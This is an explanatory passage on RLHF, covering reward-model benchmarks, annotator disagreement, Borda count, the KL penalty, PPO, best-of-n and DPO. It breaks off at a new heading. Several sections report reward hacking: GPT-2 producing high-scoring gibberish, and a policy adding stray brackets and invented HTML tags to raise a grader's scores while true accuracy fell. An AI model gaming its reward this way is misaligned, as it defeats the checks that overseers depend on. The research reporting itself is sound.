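Researchers usually test a reward model, as on RewardBench, by measuring how often it scores the preferred response higher in comparisons it did not train on. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) measured 72.6% accuracy for a standard reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

A reward model can't predict every choice correctly if annotators disagree. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. Two people would agree that often if each independently sided with the majority 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Even a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would then match an individual annotator in only about 84% of comparisons.

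Many newer benchmarks avoid this limit by using responses with a known difference in quality. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models that led the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new test.

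The best model in their 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the company Skywork, scored 84.1%. It got 98.4% on spotting off-topic responses and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on judging whether a response obeyed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model that Malik and colleagues used as a judge, scored 79.5%.

RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests whether presentation misleads a reward model. Its hard comparisons pair a plain correct response with a more elaborate wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for several Skywork models. A 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 got 42.1% of the hard comparisons right, worse than guessing, but 88.9% of the easy ones. A later 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 million preference pairs, got 93.5% of the hard comparisons right and 96.0% overall. Better training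 data evidently made up for the much smaller network.

Reward models do worse on tests that measure what people like. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 reward models, and the best predicted human choices 70.6% of the time on a benchmark called PPE. The comparison did not include the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs, so this may not be the highest score reached.

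Accuracy also varies with the subject. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), one Skywork model scored about 80% on HelpSteer3, 66% on the creative-writing test LitBench, and 53%, little better than guessing, on another writing test, WPB. A larger model that reasoned in words before judging scored only 69% on LitBench and 64% on WPB.

High accuracy in a reward model does not guarantee a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. RewardBench 2 scores track results more closely when a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues found that the reward model should also come from the same model family as the policy, or results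 could suffer badly.

### What the score leaves open

Only the gap between two scores affects the loss, so the choices don't determine the scores themselves. Adding 100 to scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gives 101.2 and 100.4, which fit an annotator's choice equally well. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. A poem with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 1. Developers can fix the scale by convention, for example by setting one response's score to zero, but this adds no information about quality.

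The chosen response may also be wrong. Suppose a third reply tells the user with a cold to take the antibiotics for fourteen days, and an annotator compares it with Reply A, which recommends seven. The annotator can reasonably prefer Reply A, but training then raises its score even though it recommends useless medicine. Annotators can't record that both replies are bad unless the project lets them reject the pair.

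The gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other, which can differ from how much better it is. If 99% of annotators prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. If a dangerous error is hard to notice and only 60% prefer the reply without it, the gap is 0.41. The spelling mistake would then lower the reward far more than the dangerous error.

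Part of RewardBench 2 tests whether the gaps between scores are sensible, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, training might do more to make a policy say "red" instead of "green" than to stop it saying "brown". The model with the highest overall score on RewardBench 2 scored 81.2% on this part, below several models with lower overall scores.

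### When annotators want different things

Suppose a student has failed an exam and asks a chatbot what to do. One reply gives a revision timetable and the other offers comfort. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer the timetable and 40% firmly prefer comfort, the fitted gap between the two replies' reward scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator only slightly preferred the timetable and chose it 60% of the time.

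These situations call for different behaviour. If everyone slightly prefers the timetable, a policy that always gives it will seldom disappoint anyone much. If the annotators are firmly divided, the same policy gives two students in five the reply they don't want. A developer could tell the situations apart by asking the same people again, because people with firm preferences would repeat their choices. But the ordinary loss does not use annotators' identities, and most projects collect only one judgement per pair.

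When annotators disagree, they often seem firmly divided. Wang, He and colleagues examined repeated judgements in two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. In HelpSteer2, 24% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs when asked which response was better overall, but agreed completely on 87% when asked which was less harmful.

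People can see the same qualities in a response but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare pairs of responses overall and on particular qualities, such as level of detail. On 21 pairs that had divided AI judges, the people agreed on 93% of the judgements about particular qualities but only 58% of the overall choices. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked difficult cases.

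A much larger experiment with 21 AI judges gave similar results. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 86% of their judgements about particular qualities. They agreed less often on factual accuracy, at 64%, so different priorities don't explain every disagreement.

The result also depends on whom the developer hires. If it replaced some of its annotators with people who preferred comforting responses, the scores could reverse even if the responses stayed the same. Kirk, Bean and colleagues surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) and considered it still unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective values.

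### Preference cycles

A single score forces preferences into a consistent order. If the timetable scores above comfort and comfort scores above a joke, the timetable must score above the joke. The Bradley–Terry model also determines the probability of that third preference from the other two. If each of the first two has a probability of 0.69, each score gap is about 0.8, so the timetable scores about 1.6 above the joke and must be preferred to it with a probability of about 0.83.

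Groups do not always have such an order, even when every member does. Suppose the annotators fall into three equal groups:

- One group ranks the timetable first, comfort second and the joke third.
- Another ranks comfort first, the joke second and the timetable third.
- Another ranks the joke first, the timetable second and comfort third.

Two-thirds of annotators then prefer the timetable reply to the comforting one, two-thirds prefer the comforting reply to the joke, and two-thirds prefer the joke to the timetable. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair, so the reward model loses the two-thirds majority in each comparison.

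### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the Bradley–Terry loss does when the data omit something that affects the choices, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. They call this missing information hidden context. They proved that the fitted scores put responses in the same order as a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks each response by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

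This can overrule a majority. For the student's three replies, suppose 60% of annotators rank the timetable first, comfort second and the joke third, while 40% rank comfort first, the joke second and the timetable third.

| Reply | Share preferring it to the timetable | Share preferring it to comfort | Share preferring it to the joke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
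| Comfort | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Joke | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Comfort gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators like the timetable best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives scores of about 0.31 for comfort, 0 for the timetable and −1.24 for the joke. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer comfort to the timetable, when in fact 60% prefer the timetable. Without the joke, the timetable would have scored 0.41 higher than comfort. Including the joke changed which reply the policy learns to give, even though nobody ranks the joke first.

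Comfort is a reasonable compromise, because no one ranks it last, while 40% rank the timetable last. But the developer did not choose to compromise, and the outcome depends on which responses happened to be in the comparisons.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour the timetable pretended to like comfort least, comfort's average would fall to 40% and the timetable would win.

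The choices also do not record how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, because it is irrelevant to them. Suppose the information is a minor nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1 to each, and is worth +20 to each of the other 20%. Including it has an average value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out.

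Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always rank responses by their average value to people using comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. The scores do follow the average if hidden differences affect every response in the same random way, but they can depart from it when a few responses matter far more to some people than to others. The researchers acknowledge that giving intense preferences more weight could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

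Hidden context affects real training data too. Anthropic's annotators judged some conversations by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the standard reward model's input doesn't show which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher 3.7% of the time, but was no better than guessing at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets judged helpfulness fairly well, with 68.2% accuracy, but scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time.

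### Giving each response a range of scores

One remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model outputs an average and a spread, and training widens the spread where annotators' choices conflict. A developer can then rank responses cautiously, using a score near the bottom of each response's range. Their best cautious model reduced the preference for harmful responses from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it ranked responses by average score.

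An average and a spread imply a single peak, so they cannot describe two opposed camps. Wang, He and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a score in small steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters. The diffusion model averaged 66.2% across their benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for an ordinary reward model with the same training data and underlying network.

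The range of scores itself helped less than this suggests. Penalising responses with widely spread scores improved the choice of the best response by less than 0.4 percentage points. The clusters are also an unreliable sign of disagreement, since they appeared for 63% of responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings but also for 38% of those on which annotators roughly agreed. The best single-score model in the comparison averaged 76.9%, far above the diffusion model, though it was trained on different data.

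### Giving each person or group a score

A range of scores shows that people disagree, but not which reply a particular student should get. Personalised reward models try to determine this by using a score r(x, y, z), where z describes the user's tastes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers z as a hidden variable. The chatbot could then give the timetable to one student and comfort to another.

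Learning z is difficult because anonymous choices between two replies look the same whether 60% of people firmly prefer one or everyone slightly prefers it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that learning about such hidden differences requires comparisons of three responses. A ranking of three shows which preferences go together in the same person, but takes the annotator longer.

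General reward models often fail to pick the response that suits a particular person. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability, even the best model did not score above 76% in any subject area.

Cao and colleagues adapted an AI judge by keeping its assessments of 87 separate qualities and refitting only the weight of each one. This raised average agreement with the reference choices from 66.5% to 72.0%, and 256 labelled comparisons per dataset were enough for much of the gain. They adapted the judges to whole datasets, so it is still unclear how well the method works for individuals, who will seldom supply 256 comparisons.

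When a reply has to serve everyone, a developer must decide how to trade one group's preferences against another's. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes searching for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no change could make one group better off without making another worse off. This rules out policies that are needlessly bad for someone. But always giving the timetable and always giving comfort can both be Pareto-optimal, so the developer still has to choose between them.

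### Nash learning

Nash learning does not use a reward score. Instead, a model takes two responses as input and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other, so it can represent cyclic preferences. Training then looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. In game theory, such a policy is called a Nash equilibrium.

In the example with three equal groups, the equilibrium policy gives the timetable, comfort and the joke a third of the time each. Against a policy that always gives the timetable, it ties when it also gives the timetable, wins a third of the time with comfort and wins two-thirds of the time with the joke. Counting a tie as half a win, its average win rate is one half.

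When one reply beats every other, Nash learning always gives that reply. In the example where 60% rank the timetable first, the policy would give the timetable every time, whether or not the joke was among the comparisons. This removes the joke's odd effect but leaves the other 40% with the reply they like least.

The method also requires more computation. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 scores from an ordinary reward model, but comparing every pair takes 120 predictions. The target changes during training because the policy's opponents change along with the policy.

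### Reading choices as regret

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that when people choose between pieces of reasoning, they judge each one by where it seems to be heading and what the writer could have done instead. An unfinished solution to a maths problem may not contain a correct answer yet, but a reader can still prefer it to another attempt because it is on the right track.

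Kim and colleagues' method therefore interprets a choice as a judgement about regret. Regret is the difference between the best result achievable from a given point and the result expected after the step taken by the model that wrote the response, given how that model tends to continue. Less regret means a higher score. Calculating regret requires the probability that the model gave each token, which many public datasets don't include. They also give an approximate version that works without these probabilities.

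The regret method was tested on small models trained directly on about 16,000 preference pairs for general requests, without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot replies, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method won 55% of comparisons, adjusted for length. Direct Preference Optimization, the standard method of this kind, won 33%. But Kahneman-Tversky Optimization came close at 52% and beat the regret method on another test, Arena-Hard.

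These results show that the method can train a better policy than the standard method can, but they are weak evidence that people judge by regret, because the preference data was synthetic and AI models judged the results. The method still puts the difference between two scores through the logistic function, so it does not distinguish a firmly divided group from one in which everyone is slightly unsure.

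## How does the score change the model without making its text incoherent?

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy writing sensible text. If the policy were trained only to maximize the reward score, it could stop doing so, because a reward model trained on comparisons of fluent responses may give a high score to nonsense that no annotator has seen.

### Training on the score alone

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues showed what can happen without this penalty. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. Instead of annotators, they used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the reward was its confidence that the text was positive.

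One passage broke off mid-sentence while explaining why a woman would always love a man. The original model continued with plausible prose about a gift. The trained model wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and produced the identical continuation for passages about a dress and an exploded aircraft. The classifier scored this text at about +8, or 99.97% confidence that it was positive.

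The researchers also tried adding a bonus for varied output. The model then produced more varied gibberish that scored just as highly, including "Love this ride instantly" and the word fragment "prisingly".

A better classifier would have solved only part of the problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy gets the highest expected reward by always giving the top-scoring response. Even if the scores were perfect, a policy trained only to maximize them would give the same poem to everyone who asked for a poem about the sea.

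### The KL penalty

The usual remedy is to train on a modified reward:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The fraction is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β. If training has made it less likely, the logarithm is negative and the response gets a small bonus. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and positive otherwise.

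The penalty favours coherent text because the reference model gives random strings of words extremely low probabilities, so a policy that often wrote them would incur a large penalty. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also kept the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores were more reliable.

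However, the penalty measures how far the policy departs from the reference model, not coherence itself, let alone truth. If the reference model already recommends antibiotics for colds 70% of the time, a policy that does so equally often receives no penalty for it.

For a given reward model and β, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with the score. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

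To see why this is the best policy, rearrange the formula to give r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the modified reward and averaging over the policy's responses gives:

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second can't be positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

### Three coherent replies and one gibberish reply

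Suppose the reference model can give three coherent replies to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. A fourth, gibberish reply has a probability of one in a billion, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 5.

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three coherent probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, giving 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74. The gibberish reply's probability grows by a factor of 148 but is still negligible. Dividing by the total of 2.15 gives the first row of trained probabilities in this table:

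| | Coherent, score 0 | Coherent, score 1 | Coherent, score 2 | Gibberish, score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.0000001% |
| β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.000007% |
| β = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 0.0003% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.03% | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.001% | 99.999% |

At β = 1, the best coherent reply isn't the policy's most likely one, because the reference model rarely wrote it. Always giving that reply would score 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, or 2.3, for a total of −0.3. The untrained model's total is 0.5, and the best policy's is 0.77.

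Lowering β at first mostly raises the probability of the best coherent reply. But the gibberish reply's probability grows proportionally faster because its score is higher, and it overtakes the best coherent reply when β falls to about 0.16. A modest reduction in β can therefore change the policy from nearly always giving the best coherent reply to nearly always writing nonsense.

Real gibberish is usually much less likely than one in a billion. If the reference model gave each of 24 random tokens a probability of one in 10,000, the string's probability would be 10⁻⁹⁶. With the same scores as before, β would have to fall to about 0.014 before the string became more likely than the best coherent reply. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore use a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

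The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the original model's responses had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

Runs with the same β could still drift by very different amounts. For the style tasks, the researchers instead set a target KL divergence and had the software adjust β by up to 2% at each step to reach it. The target for positive continuations was 10, so a typical continuation was about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. That averages out to a factor of only about 1.5 for each of the 24 tokens.

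The formula also limits what training can achieve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that if the reference model gives a response zero probability, the trained policy must also give it zero. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so no response is strictly impossible. But with a sizeable penalty, training mainly changes how often the policy gives responses that the reference model could already write.

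### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief given new evidence. The reference model is the prior, or starting belief, about what to write. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the revised belief.

Suppose the reference model gives antibiotic Reply A with probability 0.7 and Reply B, the sound one, with probability 0.3, so the odds of Reply B are 3 to 7. If seven in ten annotators prefer Reply B, its fitted score is 0.85 higher, which corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 in its favour. At β = 1, multiplying the two sets of odds gives even odds, so the best policy gives each reply half the time.

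A smaller β has the same effect as counting the evidence several times. At β = 0.1, the evidence counts ten times, and the odds of Reply B rise to about 2,000 to 1. The model almost never produces Reply A, even though three in ten annotators preferred it.

This interpretation distinguishes two ways training can fail. The formula may describe a bad policy, as it does for the four replies at β = 0.1, where even a perfect training algorithm would produce gibberish. Or the formula may describe a good policy that the algorithm fails to reach.

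Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning makes the text degenerate. Another method gives comparable results by pulling the model towards a chosen set of probabilities, without maximising a reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning with the penalty works because it aims at a sensible set of probabilities, and that maximising reward is incidental.

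The argument explains well why the penalty preserves fluency and variety, but it is less useful for designing a training run. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in Anthropic's 2022 experiments. Exponentiating the score is one convention for turning it into evidence. For a rule such as "never swear", a developer could instead remove every response that contains a swear word and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

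### The sign-flip bug

The reward and the KL penalty have separate effects, as a programming error at OpenAI showed. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model kept writing natural language, but with the most negative content it could produce. The researchers had told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

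The description is confusing at first, because reversing both terms once would reward gibberish. Write d for the logarithm in the penalty, which is large when the policy favours text that the reference model finds unlikely. Training maximises the average of one of these expressions:

| Signs in the code | What training maximises | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | r − βd | Fluent text with high scores |
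| Whole expression reversed | −(r − βd) = −r + βd | Gibberish, because unlikely text earns a bonus |
| Penalty's sign reversed, then the whole expression | −(r + βd) = −r − βd | Fluent text with low scores |

Only the last row fits what happened. The bug must have flipped the score's sign once and the penalty's sign twice, which left the penalty working normally. With the three coherent replies from earlier and β = 1, the best policy under the bug would give the lowest-scoring reply 83% of the time and the highest-scoring one 2% of the time. It would still almost never produce gibberish.

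Popular retellings add details the researchers didn't report. Some say that one person made a typo or deleted a minus sign, but the paper attributes the bug to a reorganisation of the code and doesn't show the faulty line. In an online discussion titled *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter says the error became clear very early in training, and another says OpenAI turned the system off. But according to both the paper and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

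The output that the researchers called "maximally bad" was bad only by the standard of one reward model, which had learned to score the mood of short passages of fiction. They suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let annotators stop the training run.

### One round of proximal policy optimisation

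A developer can't simply calculate the best policy from the formula. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Developers instead approach the best policy gradually, by sampling responses and adjusting the model. The algorithm that became standard is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017. One round works as follows:

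1. **Write.** The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 prompts for the style tasks and 512 for summaries.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each complete response a score. The reference model reads the same response and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
3. **Apply the penalty.** The software subtracts β log(π/π_ref) at every token and usually adds the reward score at the last one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, if the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.07.
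4. **Compare with expectations.** Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between how well the response turned out and what the value model expected is called the advantage.
5. **Update.** Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also improves the value model's estimates.

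The policy then writes new responses, and the next round begins. Ziegler and colleagues repeated this until the policy had written two million responses.

Training uses the advantage because raw scores for different prompts aren't comparable. A response that scores 1 becomes more likely if the value model predicted 0.2, but less likely if it predicted 3.

PPO also limits how much each round can change the policy. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the response, and stops rewarding changes beyond a set range. With a range of 20%, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the training objective, but raising it further does not. This limit applies only to changes since the start of the round, so hundreds of small steps could still take the policy far from the reference model. The KL penalty, which is separate, grows with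 the total distance from that model.

In practice, PPO only approximates the best policy. In their test with the review classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward and found that after two million responses, the policy's reward was still well below it. Longer training closed most of the gap.

PPO also takes a lot of memory because it uses several models. In *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert lists four: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model, which is usually a large language model too. Several newer algorithms don't use a value model. One of them, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the average of the other scores from each score. If three responses score 1, 2 and 6, their advantages are −3, −1.5 and 4.5. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which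 is popular for training reasoning models, subtracts the whole group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Zeng and colleagues report that researchers use both PPO and the simpler algorithms. PPO limits how much each update changes the model because estimates from random samples can be very noisy, but some researchers argue that the noise in language-model training is too small to justify the added complexity.

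### Does training still need the penalty?

Some developers have recently dropped the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5 and recent Olmo models were trained without it on tasks with verifiable rewards, while Kimi's developers kept it to stabilize training. An automatic check of a mathematics answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, and the penalty can slow learning. On school mathematics problems with such a check, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52% accuracy without the penalty and 44% with it. A model three times the size did about equally well with or without it.

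With a reward model, the penalty helped. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on general requests and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to a fixed set of reference answers:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
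| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers propose their own alternative, gradient regularisation, which lets the policy move far from the reference model but discourages it from settling where a small change in its parameters would greatly change the reward. They argue that mistaken high scores tend to occur in such places. They acknowledge that the policy could still settle where scores are mistakenly high but change little with the parameters. GPT-4.1 nano, a small AI model, both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the table doesn't show what human annotators would prefer.

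Without regularisation, incoherent text can still appear. In another experiment, a small language model with access to the correct answers graded solutions to mathematics problems. The policy began adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised its grades while its true accuracy fell. In the larger of the two models tested, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With the KL penalty, it instead rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularisation to 67.8%.

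Another approach is to keep the penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Two complete rounds at β = 0.2 multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/0.2) twice, which is the same as one round at β = 0.1. For the four replies, this would turn a policy that writes gibberish 3% of the time into one that writes gibberish almost every time.

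Replacing the reference model worked better than the theory suggests. It raised a small model's win rate on summaries from 62% to 78%, as judged by a separate, fixed reward model, and no fixed value of β matched it. Ackermann and colleagues think the longer route leads training to a region where the reward model used in training is more accurate.

### Best-of-n

A developer can also use the reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n, the reference model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

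*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for the probability that best-of-n returns a response y. If no two responses have the same score, this probability is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower.

For the three coherent replies from earlier, one sample has a 90% chance of missing the best reply. Four samples all miss it with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time. Best-of-29 returns it 95% of the time. The KL penalty at β = 0.2 also gave the best coherent reply 95% of the time, but gave gibberish 3% of the time. Best-of-29 returns gibberish only if the reference model writes it, which has a probability of about three in 100 million.

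The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change which response it picks. If the gibberish scored 500 instead of 5, best-of-n would return it no more often, but a policy trained with the KL penalty would write it almost every time, even at β = 1.

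A reward model can suit best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, or the reverse. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. If a good response scores only slightly higher than a bad one, the ranking is correct but the advantage is small, so the policy may learn slowly.

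Best-of-n also limits how far the results can drift from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had stated as its exact value. For n = 4, this upper limit is 0.64, while the true divergence for the three coherent replies is 0.52. If a model has only two possible responses, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

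As judged by the reward model, the selected response also beats a single new response from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. This is because the new response and the n samples all come from the same source, so each is equally likely to score highest among the n + 1. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few samples.

In several experiments that Beirami and colleagues cite, best-of-n achieved higher win rates than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Its main disadvantage is the extra computation, since best-of-16 requires generating 16 responses for every answer the user sees. Developers can avoid this by training a model to imitate the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023.

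Increasing n indefinitely isn't safe either. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a large n makes the method select responses whose scores are mistakenly high, and these responses can be fluent. Sriraman and Block found that, under their assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is still an optimal way to win comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy.

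As shown earlier, the formula implies that a response's score is β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is impossible to calculate in practice, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels out:

r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B) = β log(π*(y_A | x) / π_ref(y_A | x)) − β log(π*(y_B | x) / π_ref(y_B | x))

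Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the ordinary reward-model loss and replaced the unknown best policy π* with the policy they were training:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)) − β log(π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)))

A language model can calculate every probability in this loss, so a developer can train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning. The policy also serves as a reward model, because β log(π/π_ref) scores any response.

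In the antibiotic example, the reference probabilities are 0.7 for Reply A and 0.3 for Reply B, and β = 1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero. The predicted chance that an annotator chooses Reply B is 50%, and the loss for that choice is 0.69. If training moves both probabilities to 0.5, the logarithms become 0.51 for Reply B and −0.34 for Reply A. The difference is 0.85, so the predicted chance rises to 70% and the loss falls to 0.36. If seven in ten annotators choose Reply B, training settles at these probabilities, which match the even odds that Bayes' rule gave.

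As in reward model training, each step favours the chosen response over the rejected one, and the steps shrink as the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wider margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. Without it, training keeps lowering the probability of the rejected response even after the model has learned the preference.

The weighting doesn't remove every risk to coherence. If the probabilities of both responses fall by half, the loss stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between their logarithms. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss for that pair is the same whether those are good replies or gibberish. In PPO, by contrast, the policy generates its own responses during training, so the KL penalty applies directly to any gibberish it starts producing.

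DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Later results are less favourable to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared DPO to GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, training four small models to write summaries. GRPO had the higher win rate on all four, but its lead ranged from 0.5 to 16 percentage points.

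## What do comparisons add to training on good examples?

A clean test would train one copy of a model on demonstrations and another on comparisons, using the same amount of human effort for each. Researchers have rarely done this. They usually add comparisons to a model already trained on demonstrations, so part of any improvement may come from the extra data and computation.

### Writing in a chosen style

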